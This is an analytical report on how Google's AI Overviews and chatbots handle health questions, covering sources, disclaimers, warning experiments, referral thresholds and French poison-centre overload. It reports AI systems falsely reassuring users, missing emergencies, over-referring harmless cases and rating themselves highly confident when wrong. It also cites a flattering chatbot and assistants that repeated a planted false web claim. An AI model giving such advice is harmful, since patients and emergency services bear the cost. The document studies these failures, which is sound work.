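In January 2026, The Guardian covered a study by SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing tools. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) describes how the company ran 50,807 German-language health searches from Berlin in December 2025 and collected 465,823 citations from the overviews. YouTube had the largest share, at 4.43%, although it ranked only eleventh in the ordinary results. The public broadcaster NDR had 3.04%, and the most cited medical site, MSD Manuals, had 2.08%.

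According to eWeek, Google told The Guardian that overviews show high-quality content from reputable sources regardless of format, and that health authorities and licensed professionals publish on YouTube. Google also said the SE Ranking study's findings couldn't be extrapolated beyond Germany. The study partly supports the claim about reputable sources, since 24 of the 25 most cited videos came from medical channels. But those videos made up less than 1% of the YouTube links, and SE Ranking didn't classify the rest. The American audit supports Google's point about extrapolation, because the National Institutes of Health was the most cited publisher there.

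Some of the study's other figures need care. Deda reports that government and academic sources made up about 1% of citations. That figure appears to leave out gesundheitsinformation.de, which the article calls the government's official health portal. Based on its share of citations to the ten most cited sites, the portal received about 1.25% of all citations, so including it would at least double the total. Deda also reports that overviews cited YouTube 3.5 times as often as NetDoktor, a large German health site, but the article's own counts give a ratio of 2.7. The article advertises SE Ranking's tools for tracking AI citations, so the company benefits if publishers worry about those citations.

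Hannah van Kolfschooten, a researcher in AI, health and law at the University of Basel, told The Guardian that the study showed the risks were "structural, not anecdotal". The study does show a consistent pattern in the sources, but SE Ranking didn't check whether any of the answers were wrong.

YouTube is also hard to cover with a rule based on websites, because approving the whole site would admit wellness influencers and blocking it would exclude hospitals. Google could admit only videos with its own health label, but people disagree about who deserves one. SE Ranking counted health insurers as reliable sources, while YouTube doesn't let them apply for the label. SE Ranking also rated MSD Manuals highly, although a drug maker publishes it.

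### Good sources from the wrong country

A credible page can still give advice that is wrong for the reader or recommend a service that the reader can't use. For example, the American Cancer Society's advice on Pap tests is wrong for British patients.

NHS librarians found the same mixing of countries in their own tests, where 13 testers saw summaries that combined NHS and NICE pages with American organisations, news sites and private providers, according to the NHS's *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The sources for one query about autism didn't include the National Autistic Society. The librarians suggest that adding "use only UK authoritative sources" to a search might help, but they didn't test this, and few patients would think of it. Google has told the charities that it wants to improve localisation, according to the Patient Information Forum.

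It would be better to require a local source only for details that depend on the country, such as drug names, screening programmes and phone numbers, than to limit overviews to local pages. A drug works the same way in the US and the UK, and the best study of it may come from Korea. Limiting overviews to local pages would most hurt speakers of smaller languages. Icelandic has only about 370,000 speakers and little high-quality text for a model to use, as Einarsson and colleagues point out.

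Even this wouldn't fully solve the liver test problem, because two British laboratories can use different ranges.

### Whether better sources would make answers correct

The September audit gives reasons for doubt. How well the links supported an overview was unrelated to its accuracy and completeness, and the quality of the cited pages made little difference either. Agnoli and colleagues scored the pages on two checklists for health websites. Overviews did slightly better when the cited pages scored higher on HONcode (a correlation of 0.10) and slightly worse when they scored higher on the Journal of the American Medical Association's checklist (−0.05). But the checklists mostly record details such as authors, dates and funding, so these results are weak evidence about a list of sources that physicians had chosen for their medical content.

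Retrieval can make answers worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, a 2025 evaluation, the share of GPT-4o's responses that were factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0% when the model received retrieved documents. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, it fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Both models are old, and the current Gemini may use retrieved documents better.

A list of approved sources might not have prevented the advice about fat and pancreatic cancer either, since almost any list would include the American hospitals that publish similar warnings.

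But some errors seem to have come from the pages, such as the diet advice that Mind blames on poor nutrition content. The best evidence that pages matter is the overview on multiple sclerosis that became correct after the MS Society published a page on that exact question. This is only one case, and overviews can change for other reasons, such as a new model. False pages seem to affect AI answers too. Einarsson and colleagues cite a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal web page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day.

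These findings could all be true if retrieved pages matter most on narrow questions, where the model has learned little and few other pages exist. On common topics, the model may write much the same answer whatever it retrieves. The MS Society's success supports publishing missing information more than it supports restricting sources, because a list of approved sources doesn't help if nobody has written a page that answers the question.

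Agnoli and colleagues propose comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval. That would show whether the pages matter, but not whether a better list would help. To find out, researchers could have the same model answer the same questions in four ways:

- without any search results;
- with results from the open web;
- with trusted publishers ranked higher;
- with only an approved list suited to the reader's country.

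Physicians would then mark the answers without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers would need to run each question several times, because the answers vary. By a standard calculation, about 1,600 questions per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of listed errors from 22% to 18%. HealthBench has enough suitable questions. The researchers would also need to count refusals, since a system that answered only easy questions would otherwise look accurate.

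If Gemini did equally well without search results, a sourcing rule would probably change the links more than the advice. If the approved list reduced errors, Google could weigh that gain against the questions it left unanswered. Outsiders could run a rough version of this test with Gemini and ordinary web search, as the Icelandic team did, but only Google can test its own ranking systems.

### The cost to small publishers

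Germany has already tried an approved list with only one publisher. In November 2020, Google began showing information boxes on about 160 diseases, using text only from the health ministry's portal. NetDoktor sued, and a Munich court stopped the arrangement in February 2021. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässigkeit von auf Google vorbehaltenen Infoboxen des Bundesgesundheitsministeriums* (2021), NetDoktor's total traffic from Google had barely changed, but on mobile devices the share of people who clicked its links fell by 37.1% for bladder infections and 15.6% for haemorrhoids.

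According to Hausfeld's *Unhealthy ranking conspiracy*, an account by NetDoktor's lawyers, the court valued the diversity of good health sites more than the possible benefit to public education. The court feared that reputable publishers would go out of business and that readers would lose access to second opinions. A list with open criteria and hundreds of publishers would do much less damage, but publishers left off it could still lose readers.

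Certification also costs small publishers a larger share of their turnover. Under the Patient Information Forum's *PIF TICK certification for organisations*, a company with a turnover just under £50,000 pays £660 a year, or about 1.3%. A charity with a turnover of more than £100 million pays £3,780, or less than 0.004%. Both also need staff time to document their work.

Even publishers on the list might gain little, because readers can take the answer from the overview without visiting their sites. In the Patient Information Forum survey, more than six in ten organisations had lost web traffic since overviews launched, most commonly between 11% and 25%, and one in ten said the loss was affecting their income. SISTRIX, another company that sells search tools, estimates in *AI Overviews in Germany* that herzstiftung.de, a heart charity's site, loses almost 30% of its clicks from ordinary results.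 Press Gazette quotes advice that publishers should move away from content that "merely reflects established consensus". Health overviews need that content, so a sourcing rule could come to depend on pages that fewer publishers can afford to maintain.

Anyone can also copy what the MS Society did. A supplement seller could publish a page that answers a narrow question about its own product for the model to find. A list of approved sources would make this much harder, which may be a better reason to have one than any improvement in the average answer. Approved publishers would still have an incentive to write for the model, with a separate page for every likely search, even though a newly diagnosed patient might need one page that explains the whole condition.

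## Warnings, and how readers use the answers

Google already attaches a warning to health overviews. A warning doesn't change the overview or its sources, so how much it protects people depends on whether they see it and then doubt the answer, check it or take it to a doctor.

### In small print at the end

In February 2026, The Guardian reported that readers saw no disclaimer when a health overview first appeared. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint of the article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, they had to press "Show more" and go to the end of the longer answer to find one, in a smaller, lighter font. In the disclaimer, Google described the overview as "for informational purposes only", told readers to "consult a professional" for medical advice or a diagnosis, and added that "AI responses may include mistakes".

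Google didn't deny any of this, but a spokesperson said that overviews also often mention seeking medical attention in the answer itself, when appropriate. The audits found that overviews often did this for emergencies but rarely for everyday questions about baby care.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, had described almost the same small print at the end of overviews the year before. It is unclear whether the disclaimer has moved since The Guardian's report. Google did change that part of the page in May 2026, when it added an "Ask Anything" box at the bottom of every overview, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

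Tom Bishop, head of patient information at the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan, told The Guardian that the disclaimer should be the first thing people see, in the same type size as the rest. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-computer interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that disclaimers disrupt automatic trust and prompt people to think more critically. Bishop is surely right that more people would see a disclaimer at the top. The experimental evidence is much weaker for Pataranutaporn's claim about how people would respond to it.

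### Fewer disclaimers from the models

Some warnings come from the model, as part of its answer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 language models, three times each. The one model from 2022 included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

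The rates behind these averages varied widely between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and accounts for about 85% of that year's average. On questions about test results, such as liver blood tests, its rate was 99%. Its 2025 successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included a disclaimer in 2.1% of its answers overall and in none of those about test results.

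Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements about the model's limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and not advice to see a doctor. This may explain why other studies, cited in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), found disclaimers in about 70% to 100% of chatbot replies. Sharma and colleagues also used the models through the programming interface, so they would have missed anything a company prints around an answer, including Google's small print. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the count doesn't cover current ones.

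In a parallel test on medical images, the models that diagnosed more accurately included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Fewer warnings are reasonable for a tool that makes fewer mistakes, but they give patients less reason to suspect the errors that remain. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is.

### What people do after reading an overview

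Few people open a link to check an overview, although that is the easiest way to do it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to be tracked in March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1%. When it had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

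Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as PPC Land (2025) reported. The study does have weaknesses. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page from the one it recorded. Overviews also appear more often for long queries and questions, and people might click on fewer results for those searches even without an overview.

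Pew's researchers tested the second possibility in a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). They adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, and both differences remained. The link between overviews and ending the session was weaker for queries phrased as questions. They also note that on a phone, an overview may show no sources until the reader presses "Show more".

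The field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite gives better evidence of cause, because it assigned people at random. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had participants install a browser extension that hid overviews from some of them for two weeks. On searches where Google would normally show an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for those who didn't. Overviews raised the share of these searches with no click to an outside website from 54% to 72%. In a later summary for ProMarket, the researchers reported slightly larger estimates of both effects.

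Nearly all of the effect on clicks came from overviews at the top of the page, and those lower down made no measurable difference. Google might therefore get more people to read the sources by moving health overviews below the first few results than by adding a warning. But Agarwal and Sen didn't vary the position themselves, so the searches with lower overviews may have been of a different kind.

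None of these studies looked at health searches separately, and people may take more care with those than with other searches. In the Annenberg survey of 1,653 US adults in April 2025, 65% of people who look for health information online said they always or often follow links after an AI answer. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked through on only 28% of searches with an overview. Caution about health may explain some of that gap, but people probably also overestimate how often they check.

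Leaving without clicking a link can be the right response, as when someone reads that crushing chest pain needs an ambulance and calls one. Leaving is more worrying in the liver search, where an ordinary page might have explained what the overview left out.

### Links that nobody opens

Links affect even readers who don't open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 US adults. The answers covered nine questions, including how often adults need vaccines. Reference links raised people's trust in an answer, and broken, irrelevant or invented links raised it as much as valid ones.

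Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also found that citations raised trust in a commercial chatbot's answers, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

The links on health overviews are better than random, but the September audit suggests that the linked pages support only somewhat more than half of the statements researchers could check. Readers who take the links as a sign of quality will therefore be too confident about many statements, and any warning has to counter that overconfidence.

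However, readers don't fully trust AI answers. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of people who search for health information online considered AI-generated health information reliable, but only 8% called it very reliable. Li and Aral found that people trusted the same text less when told that AI had written it than when it appeared as an ordinary search result. The "AI Overview" label may already serve as a mild warning for some readers.

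### People and chatbots on medical scenarios

The largest experiment on how the public uses AI for medical decisions is a randomised trial of chatbots, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026 and summarised in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026). Bean, Rocher and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to suggest what the condition might be and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

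The researchers assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each used one chatbot model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth, the control group, could use whatever they liked, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the results for the models, and heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* adds those for the control group:

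| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | no more than 34.5% | no more than 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were therefore worse than the control group at identifying the condition, and no better at deciding what to do.

Part of the loss happened during the conversation. Participants often left out details the model needed, and small changes in wording could produce very different answers. As a result, the models named at least one relevant condition in only 65% to 73% of conversations, about 22 to 30 percentage points lower than when they were tested alone.

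A further loss of at least 30 points came after the model had given a correct answer. Participants had a relevant condition on the screen but didn't adopt it, often because they couldn't tell it apart from the poor suggestions that came with it.

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the score for the models alone is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote those queries. This is a fair objection to the first loss, which partly measures the difference between an expert's description and a patient's, but it doesn't explain the second. Another limitation is that the participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache knows details that no scenario includes, but may be too frightened or unwell to describe them clearly.

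All three models are now old. Newer ones could reduce the first loss by asking for missing details, and the second by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list. More medical knowledge would help much less with identifying conditions, since the old models already did that correctly 94.9% of the time on their own. It could help more with choosing what to do, which they got right only 56.3% of the time. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with members of the public to find out, because the models' scores on their own poorly predicted how well people did when using them.

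The trial didn't test overviews, but an overview also depends on what the reader types, and often lists several possible causes for the reader to choose between. The results also suggest a risk in general warnings. Many participants already failed to use correct answers, and telling them to be more doubtful could have made that worse.

### What warnings have changed in experiments

Detailed warnings can lower people's trust in AI health answers. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, divided 500 US adults into five groups. One saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" under example health conversations. The other four first went through a set of cards that each explained an AI risk and gave an example of a bad answer. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about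 general AI risks. For medical questions, the cards also made people less inclined to prefer AI to an ordinary search.

But the cards didn't make people any more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was slightly lower with the cards (3.85 against 3.97), a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who understood AI better, though, those who saw the cards felt more confident in their decisions than those who saw only the standard line.

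The experiment may make warnings look more effective than they would be on a search page, because participants had to wait five seconds on each card and rate its importance. Someone looking up a rash wouldn't have to do either. Zhou and colleagues also measured attitudes, not what people did. Since every participant in the comparison group saw the standard line, the results can't show whether that line has any effect.

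Studies outside health that come closer to measuring behaviour are discouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to flatter them, some with a warning banner above the conversation. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI made no measurable difference to how people saw it. Labels that warned about flattery lowered trust slightly, but had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some participants were told to stay sceptical and check each piece of AI advice. Their performance improved in only one experiment.

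There is very little evidence on whether a more prominent position would help. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts with a disclaimer in small print at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top, or not at all. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.26 for those who saw the banner, so the question can't have measured influence well. The study was also far too small to rule out a useful effect.

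Denecke and Gabarron asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from about half to nearly nine in ten for answers with a disclaimer, and from about four in ten to nearly nine in ten for answers without one. The researchers didn't vary the disclaimer separately from the quality of the advice, so these ranges don't show the disclaimer's effect. They also found that 36% of participants accepted an answer that wrongly attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, and these participants needed to know what was wrong with that particular answer.

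Moving Google's disclaimer to the top would take little effort and would reach people who never press "Show more". It would probably make some of them trust the overview less, but the experiments give little reason to think it would help them tell a wrong answer from a right one, or that many would act differently.

### Warnings about a particular answer

The warning "AI responses may include mistakes" applies equally to every overview, so readers who take it seriously have to check them all, including those on minor concerns such as baby acne. Readers who get used to the warning won't check any. A specific warning, such as "this range does not apply to children", shows which readers should be careful and why.

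For the liver search, a specific warning could include the advice about laboratory ranges and false reassurance that the British Liver Trust found missing. For the pancreatic cancer search, it could tell people who have lost weight to speak to their dietitian before cutting down on fat. Readers could act on either warning without knowing anything about AI. Denecke and Gabarron recommend this kind of warning, tied to the symptom and paired with something the person can do.

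Choosing the right warning is difficult for a model because a caveat it leaves out of its answer is likely to be missing from the warning too. Such caveats were much of what overviews left out in the September audit.

Google could partly avoid this by having clinicians write fixed warnings for common types of answer. Any overview that gave a normal range for a blood test could carry the same two-sentence warning, next to the numbers and above the "Show more" button. The software would only need to detect a range in the overview. Fixed warnings wouldn't work for unusual questions, but they would cover many routine ones, however the reader worded the search.

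Another option is to mark the model's less certain statements. Li and Aral tested this with coloured highlighting, which lowered trust in the answer whether the colours indicated high or low confidence. Readers seem to have taken any marking as a bad sign instead of using it to tell strong statements from weak ones. A warning in plain words might avoid that problem.

The case for specific warnings still rests mostly on reasoning, since none of these experiments tested a caveat about one particular answer. Researchers could test one with a browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's, which could show people the same health overview with no warning, Google's general disclaimer or a specific caveat, and record whether they opened a link. They could then survey people on what they had understood and whether they still planned to go to their appointment. If the specific caveat helped people with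 serious symptoms without sending everyone else to a doctor, Google would have good reason to put such caveats in the visible part of the answer.

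## Telling people when and where to seek care

A good warning often has to say whom to contact and how soon. This safeguard, called escalation, directs the reader to a human service such as an emergency number, a poison centre, a helpline or a doctor. It can go wrong by not referring people who need care (under-referral) or by referring people who don't (over-referral).

### Four decisions

Suppose a parent types "toddler bit dishwasher tablet" into Google. To refer them properly, the system has to make four decisions:

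1. Is there a warning sign? Here there are two, a small child and a cleaning product.
2. How urgent is it? A child who is struggling to breathe needs help faster than one who spat the tablet out.
3. Which service fits? It could be an ambulance, a poison centre, a family doctor or nobody.
4. Which phone number works where this parent lives?

Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits* describes a pregnant woman who accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI platform what to do. The platform directed her to the American Poison Help line and gave the correct number, and she was speaking to a specialist within minutes.

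AI has also reassured people who needed a warning. Drummond's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* describes a man in Japan who grilled foraged mushrooms after AI told him they were edible, and was vomiting within half an hour. A 19-year-old in California died after combining kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax. ChatGPT had told him the combination would "smooth out" his high.

### The French poison centres

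The best-documented case of over-referral comes from France, where AI Overviews arrived in July 2026. The country's eight poison centres answer the phone day and night, and the Paris centre alone handles about 40,000 poisoning cases a year. On 26 November, the news agency AFP reported that the centres had been overloaded since the summer (*Manger du moisi, c'est grave?*, Noovo Info, 2026).

In July and August, calls to poison centres rose by 51% in Bordeaux, 33% in Lyon, 22% in Toulouse and 78% in Marseille. Jérôme Langrand, head of the Paris centre, said increases there had peaked at more than 100%. Katharina Von Fabeck, head of the Marseille centre, told AFP that the increase there had recently reached 140%. However, Korvaul (2026), in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?*, describes the 140% as a daily peak, which would make the average lower.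 Korvaul also reports that Toulouse now takes 250 to 300 calls a day instead of about 100. This fits the 22% rise if most of the increase there came after August.

Many of the calls were about harmless events. People asked whether they could eat a yoghurt that was a day out of date, or a salad that had had a slug in it. Another caller had read that apple cores contain cyanide, according to Cedar News' *L’IA me dit qu’il y a du cyanure dans un trognon* (2026). The seeds can release a little cyanide, but those in one core don't release enough to poison anyone.

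Langrand said that in at least half of calls, people mentioned consulting Google or ChatGPT. Some apologised for ringing about something they thought was minor, and explained that the AI had frightened them and given them the centre's number. These callers had judged the risk correctly before they read the AI's answer.

The extra calls are dangerous because emergency doctors use the same line. Von Fabeck said they call it about comatose patients who urgently need an antidote. Marseille gets 40 calls an hour between 6.30 pm and 10 pm, and only one staff member is on duty overnight. Two doctors have already quit, according to AFP. The report doesn't describe any patient who was harmed by the wait.

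On 14 October, the association of French poison centres asked the health ministry for 2 million euros a year to cope with the calls. The ministry told AFP it was studying solutions. One doctor wrote to Google, Mistral AI and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, asking them to improve their tools' answers, but had received no reply when AFP published its article.

### Whether AI Overviews caused the rise

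The timing is the strongest evidence. Langrand dates the surge to 23 July. Google launched the feature on 22 July, according to a post by Google's Rajan Patel quoted in *Google AI Overviews Roll Out in France* (Gabe, 2026). People in France had already used ChatGPT for years, so chatbots alone are unlikely to explain a sudden change that week. But Google launched AI Mode and other AI search features on the same day, and the call figures can't separate their effects from those of overviews.

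The season could also explain the calls, since the AFP article doesn't say whether the centres compared July and August with the same months of 2025 or with the spring. Wasp and hornet stings are more common in summer, but calls about them are far too rare to matter here. Anses' *Toxicovigilance Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), from the French agency that coordinates poison monitoring, counts 6,022 calls about bee, wasp and hornet stings over ten years. Even if they all came in four summer months, that would be about five a day nationwide. Other exposures also peak in summer, and mushroom poisonings could have added to the autumn calls, but neither would explain why so many people were asking about yoghurt.

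The increases are also far above normal growth in neighbouring countries. Requests to the Swiss centre rose by almost 4% in 2024, a record year, according to Tox Info Suisse's *Rapport annuel 2024*.

Callers' accounts are consistent with the size of the rise. If a centre's calls double from 100 a day to 200, and half the callers mention AI or Google, those 100 callers could account for the whole increase. But some of them would have rung anyway, and may only have used Google to look up the number. Staff would also be more likely to notice mentions of AI once they suspected a connection.

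Overviews had presumably reached Belgium by 2025, and the Belgian poison centre noticed calls that followed AI searches that year. According to the Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport Annuel 2025* (2026), some of these referrals were very apt, while others concerned situations with no risk of poisoning. Yet the centre's calls about possible exposures rose by only 1.33%, and those about food by 2.16%, so overviews don't always cause a large rise in calls. Perhaps Google showed fewer of them in Belgium, or the 2025 version of Gemini recommended the centre less often. The Belgian figures also stop before the summer of 2026, and Von Fabeck said that the centre had since changed its website to deal with the problem.

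Google's new AI features probably caused much of the French increase, though how much is uncertain. The centres log every call, so they could learn more by comparing the weeks before and after 22 July with the same weeks of 2025, separately for members of the public and for hospital doctors. If overviews were responsible, calls from the public about harmless food should have risen sharply, while calls from hospitals should have barely changed.

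Dutch GPs have a similar complaint, but with less evidence. Drimble's *Huisartsen worden overspoeld door extra belletjes na advies van Google AI* (2026), a summary of a newspaper story, reports that out-of-hours services are getting more calls from worried patients, partly because AI search so often advises people to call the GP. Doctors say this has led to longer waits and more irritation. The summary gives no figures, and other things also kept these services busy in 2026, such as the June heatwave (Bremmers, *Hittegolven leiden tot meer bezoek huisartsenspoedpost*, 2026).

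### Emergencies that chatbots missed

Tests of chatbots have found under-referral as well as over-referral, sometimes in the same product, so making Google's system refer fewer people might not be enough. None of these tests covered overviews, which did well on emergencies in the September audit (94.9% advised care with appropriate urgency).

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely reported test. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise people on how urgently to see a clinician. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down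 the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

In clear emergencies, it chose a less urgent option in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). In clear non-urgent cases, it chose a more urgent option in 83 of 128 (64.8%), usually a routine appointment and never the emergency department.

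The 51.6% figure is fragile because the 64 responses came from just four vignettes about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma response, the model identified an early sign of failing breathing but dismissed it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 responses to a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis. The model seems more likely to miss an emergency that is still developing than a textbook one.

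Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the test's format produced much of the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the model pick a letter from A to D and banned it from asking questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four emergency vignettes to six general-purpose models, but not to ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. The models rated urgency too low in 17% of responses with the original format, 50% when answering a patient-style message freely, and 21% when answering that message with a letter.

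All the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scale counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". The rebuttal therefore shows that 51.6% isn't a reliable estimate of how often AI misses emergencies. It is less reassuring about asthma, because someone whose breathing is failing may not be able to wait until the end of the day.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a later test of respiratory questions, found lower but not negligible rates of under-referral. ChatGPT-5.5 advised less urgent care than needed in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. On high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. Each model over-referred in 5% to 7% of responses. Newer models have since replaced all three.

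How patients describe their symptoms can also affect the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3% of borderline cases when friends or family had made light of the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Only about half of the changes were towards less urgent care. Chatbots may also wrongly reassure people with possible sleep apnoea who play down their symptoms, according to ICT&health's *AI-chatbots onderschatten risico slaapapneu*.

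One result from Ramaswamy and colleagues may help explain the French calls. ChatGPT Health over-referred 95.3% of non-urgent cases when they included only symptoms and history, but 34.4% when they also included findings such as test results. A Google search usually contains even less information than the cases without findings, so a cautious model has little basis for telling someone to stay at home.

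### What a threshold does to 100,000 searches

When few people need a service, even an accurate referral rule can send it mostly people who don't need it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of every 100,000 searches about something swallowed come from people who need a poison centre. A rule that catches 95% of these and wrongly refers 10% of the rest would miss 50 people who need the centre. It would refer 950 who need it and 9,900 who don't, so fewer than one in eleven of the people referred would need to call.

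Google could make the rule stricter or looser by changing the level of risk at which it gives out the number. The rates below are also invented, but any rule involves this kind of trade-off:

| Share caught | Share wrongly referred | Referred, need it | Referred, don't need it | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 800 | 1,980 | 200 |
| 90% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 95% | 10% | 950 | 9,900 | 50 |
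| 99% | 30% | 990 | 29,700 | 10 |
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 99,000 | 0 |

Each further gain adds more needless referrals for each extra person caught. Going from 80% to 90% adds about 30 per extra person, going from 90% to 95% adds 99, and going from 95% to 99% adds 495. The last step, giving everyone the number, adds 6,930 per extra person.

Going from 90% to 95% is worthwhile if missing someone who needs the centre does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless referral. Missing a child who has swallowed a button battery easily does that much harm, because the battery can burn through the gullet within hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues make the usual argument for caution, that under-referral can lead to deaths while over-referral mainly increases the use of health services.

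The French case shows where that argument can fail. A needless call does more harm when the line is already busy, because waiting times grow much faster than the number of calls. Suppose one person answers the phone at night and calls take five minutes on average, so that they can handle 12 an hour. By a standard queueing formula, callers wait an average of 5 minutes when there are 6 calls an hour, 15 minutes when there are 9, and 55 minutes when there are 11. Over-referral can therefore also delay life-saving care, since the 50% increase from 6 to 9 calls triples the average wait for all callers, including a hospital doctor who needs an antidote and was not referred by Google.

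Published accuracy scores don't show how a rule would perform on real searches, because test questions include a far higher share of emergencies than real searches do. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 cases needed the emergency department immediately. A tool that sent everyone there would have been right half the time, whereas sending everyone to the poison centre in the swallowing example is right 1% of the time.

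Google can reduce this trade-off with a model that better distinguishes people who need urgent care from those who don't. If a system sends people who ask about old yoghurt to a poison centre and tells some people with severe asthma to wait a day, changing its threshold for recommending urgent care won't fix both errors.

### Sending people to the right number

A referral can have the right urgency and still fail because it gives the wrong phone number. Poison centre numbers, for example, differ between countries and sometimes within one. Canada has a national number, but Quebec has its own, and both are for poisonings that aren't life-threatening. Someone who is unconscious, not breathing or having a seizure needs 911 (notice on denetha.ca, 2026).

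A user's language doesn't reliably show where they are. A French speaker in Brussels needs the Belgian centre's emergency number, 070 245 245, not the one for Paris. The Belgian centre's annual report prints a different number, 02 264 96 36, in the footer of most pages, so software that copied a number from the report could easily choose the wrong one.

Google could avoid most of these errors by not letting the model write phone numbers. The model would choose the type of service, and ordinary software would insert the number for the reader's location from a checked list. Each service would regularly confirm its number, its opening hours and whom it serves. Using this list would also prevent errors like the one Mind found, where an overview named one helpline but linked to another.

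AI tools need to show crisis helplines more consistently, as well as give the right number. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested when ChatGPT Health showed its banner for 988, the American suicide and crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal blood results, it appeared in none, although blood results don't indicate the risk of suicide. In 14 other vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared at least once for only four, and it appeared more reliably for someone who had no method in mind than for people who did.

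A fixed rule would be safer here. Any search that mentions suicidal thoughts would show the local helpline, whatever else it contained. Some students and worried friends would see the helpline without needing it, but they can easily ignore a banner that doesn't tell them to call.

The model's own confidence isn't a good trigger for any of these referrals. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each decision. They reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 emergencies where they recommended less urgent care than was needed.

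### A graded rule

"Call a poison centre" is one answer to several different situations. A graded rule would separate them, for example like this:

| Situation | What the overview would tell the reader |
|---|---|
| The person is unconscious, not breathing or having a seizure | Call an ambulance now |
| They have taken too much medicine or swallowed a cleaning product, a wild mushroom or something unknown | Call the poison centre now, even if they feel well |
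| They have eaten something that is usually harmless but could make some people ill | What to watch for, who is at higher risk, and when to call |
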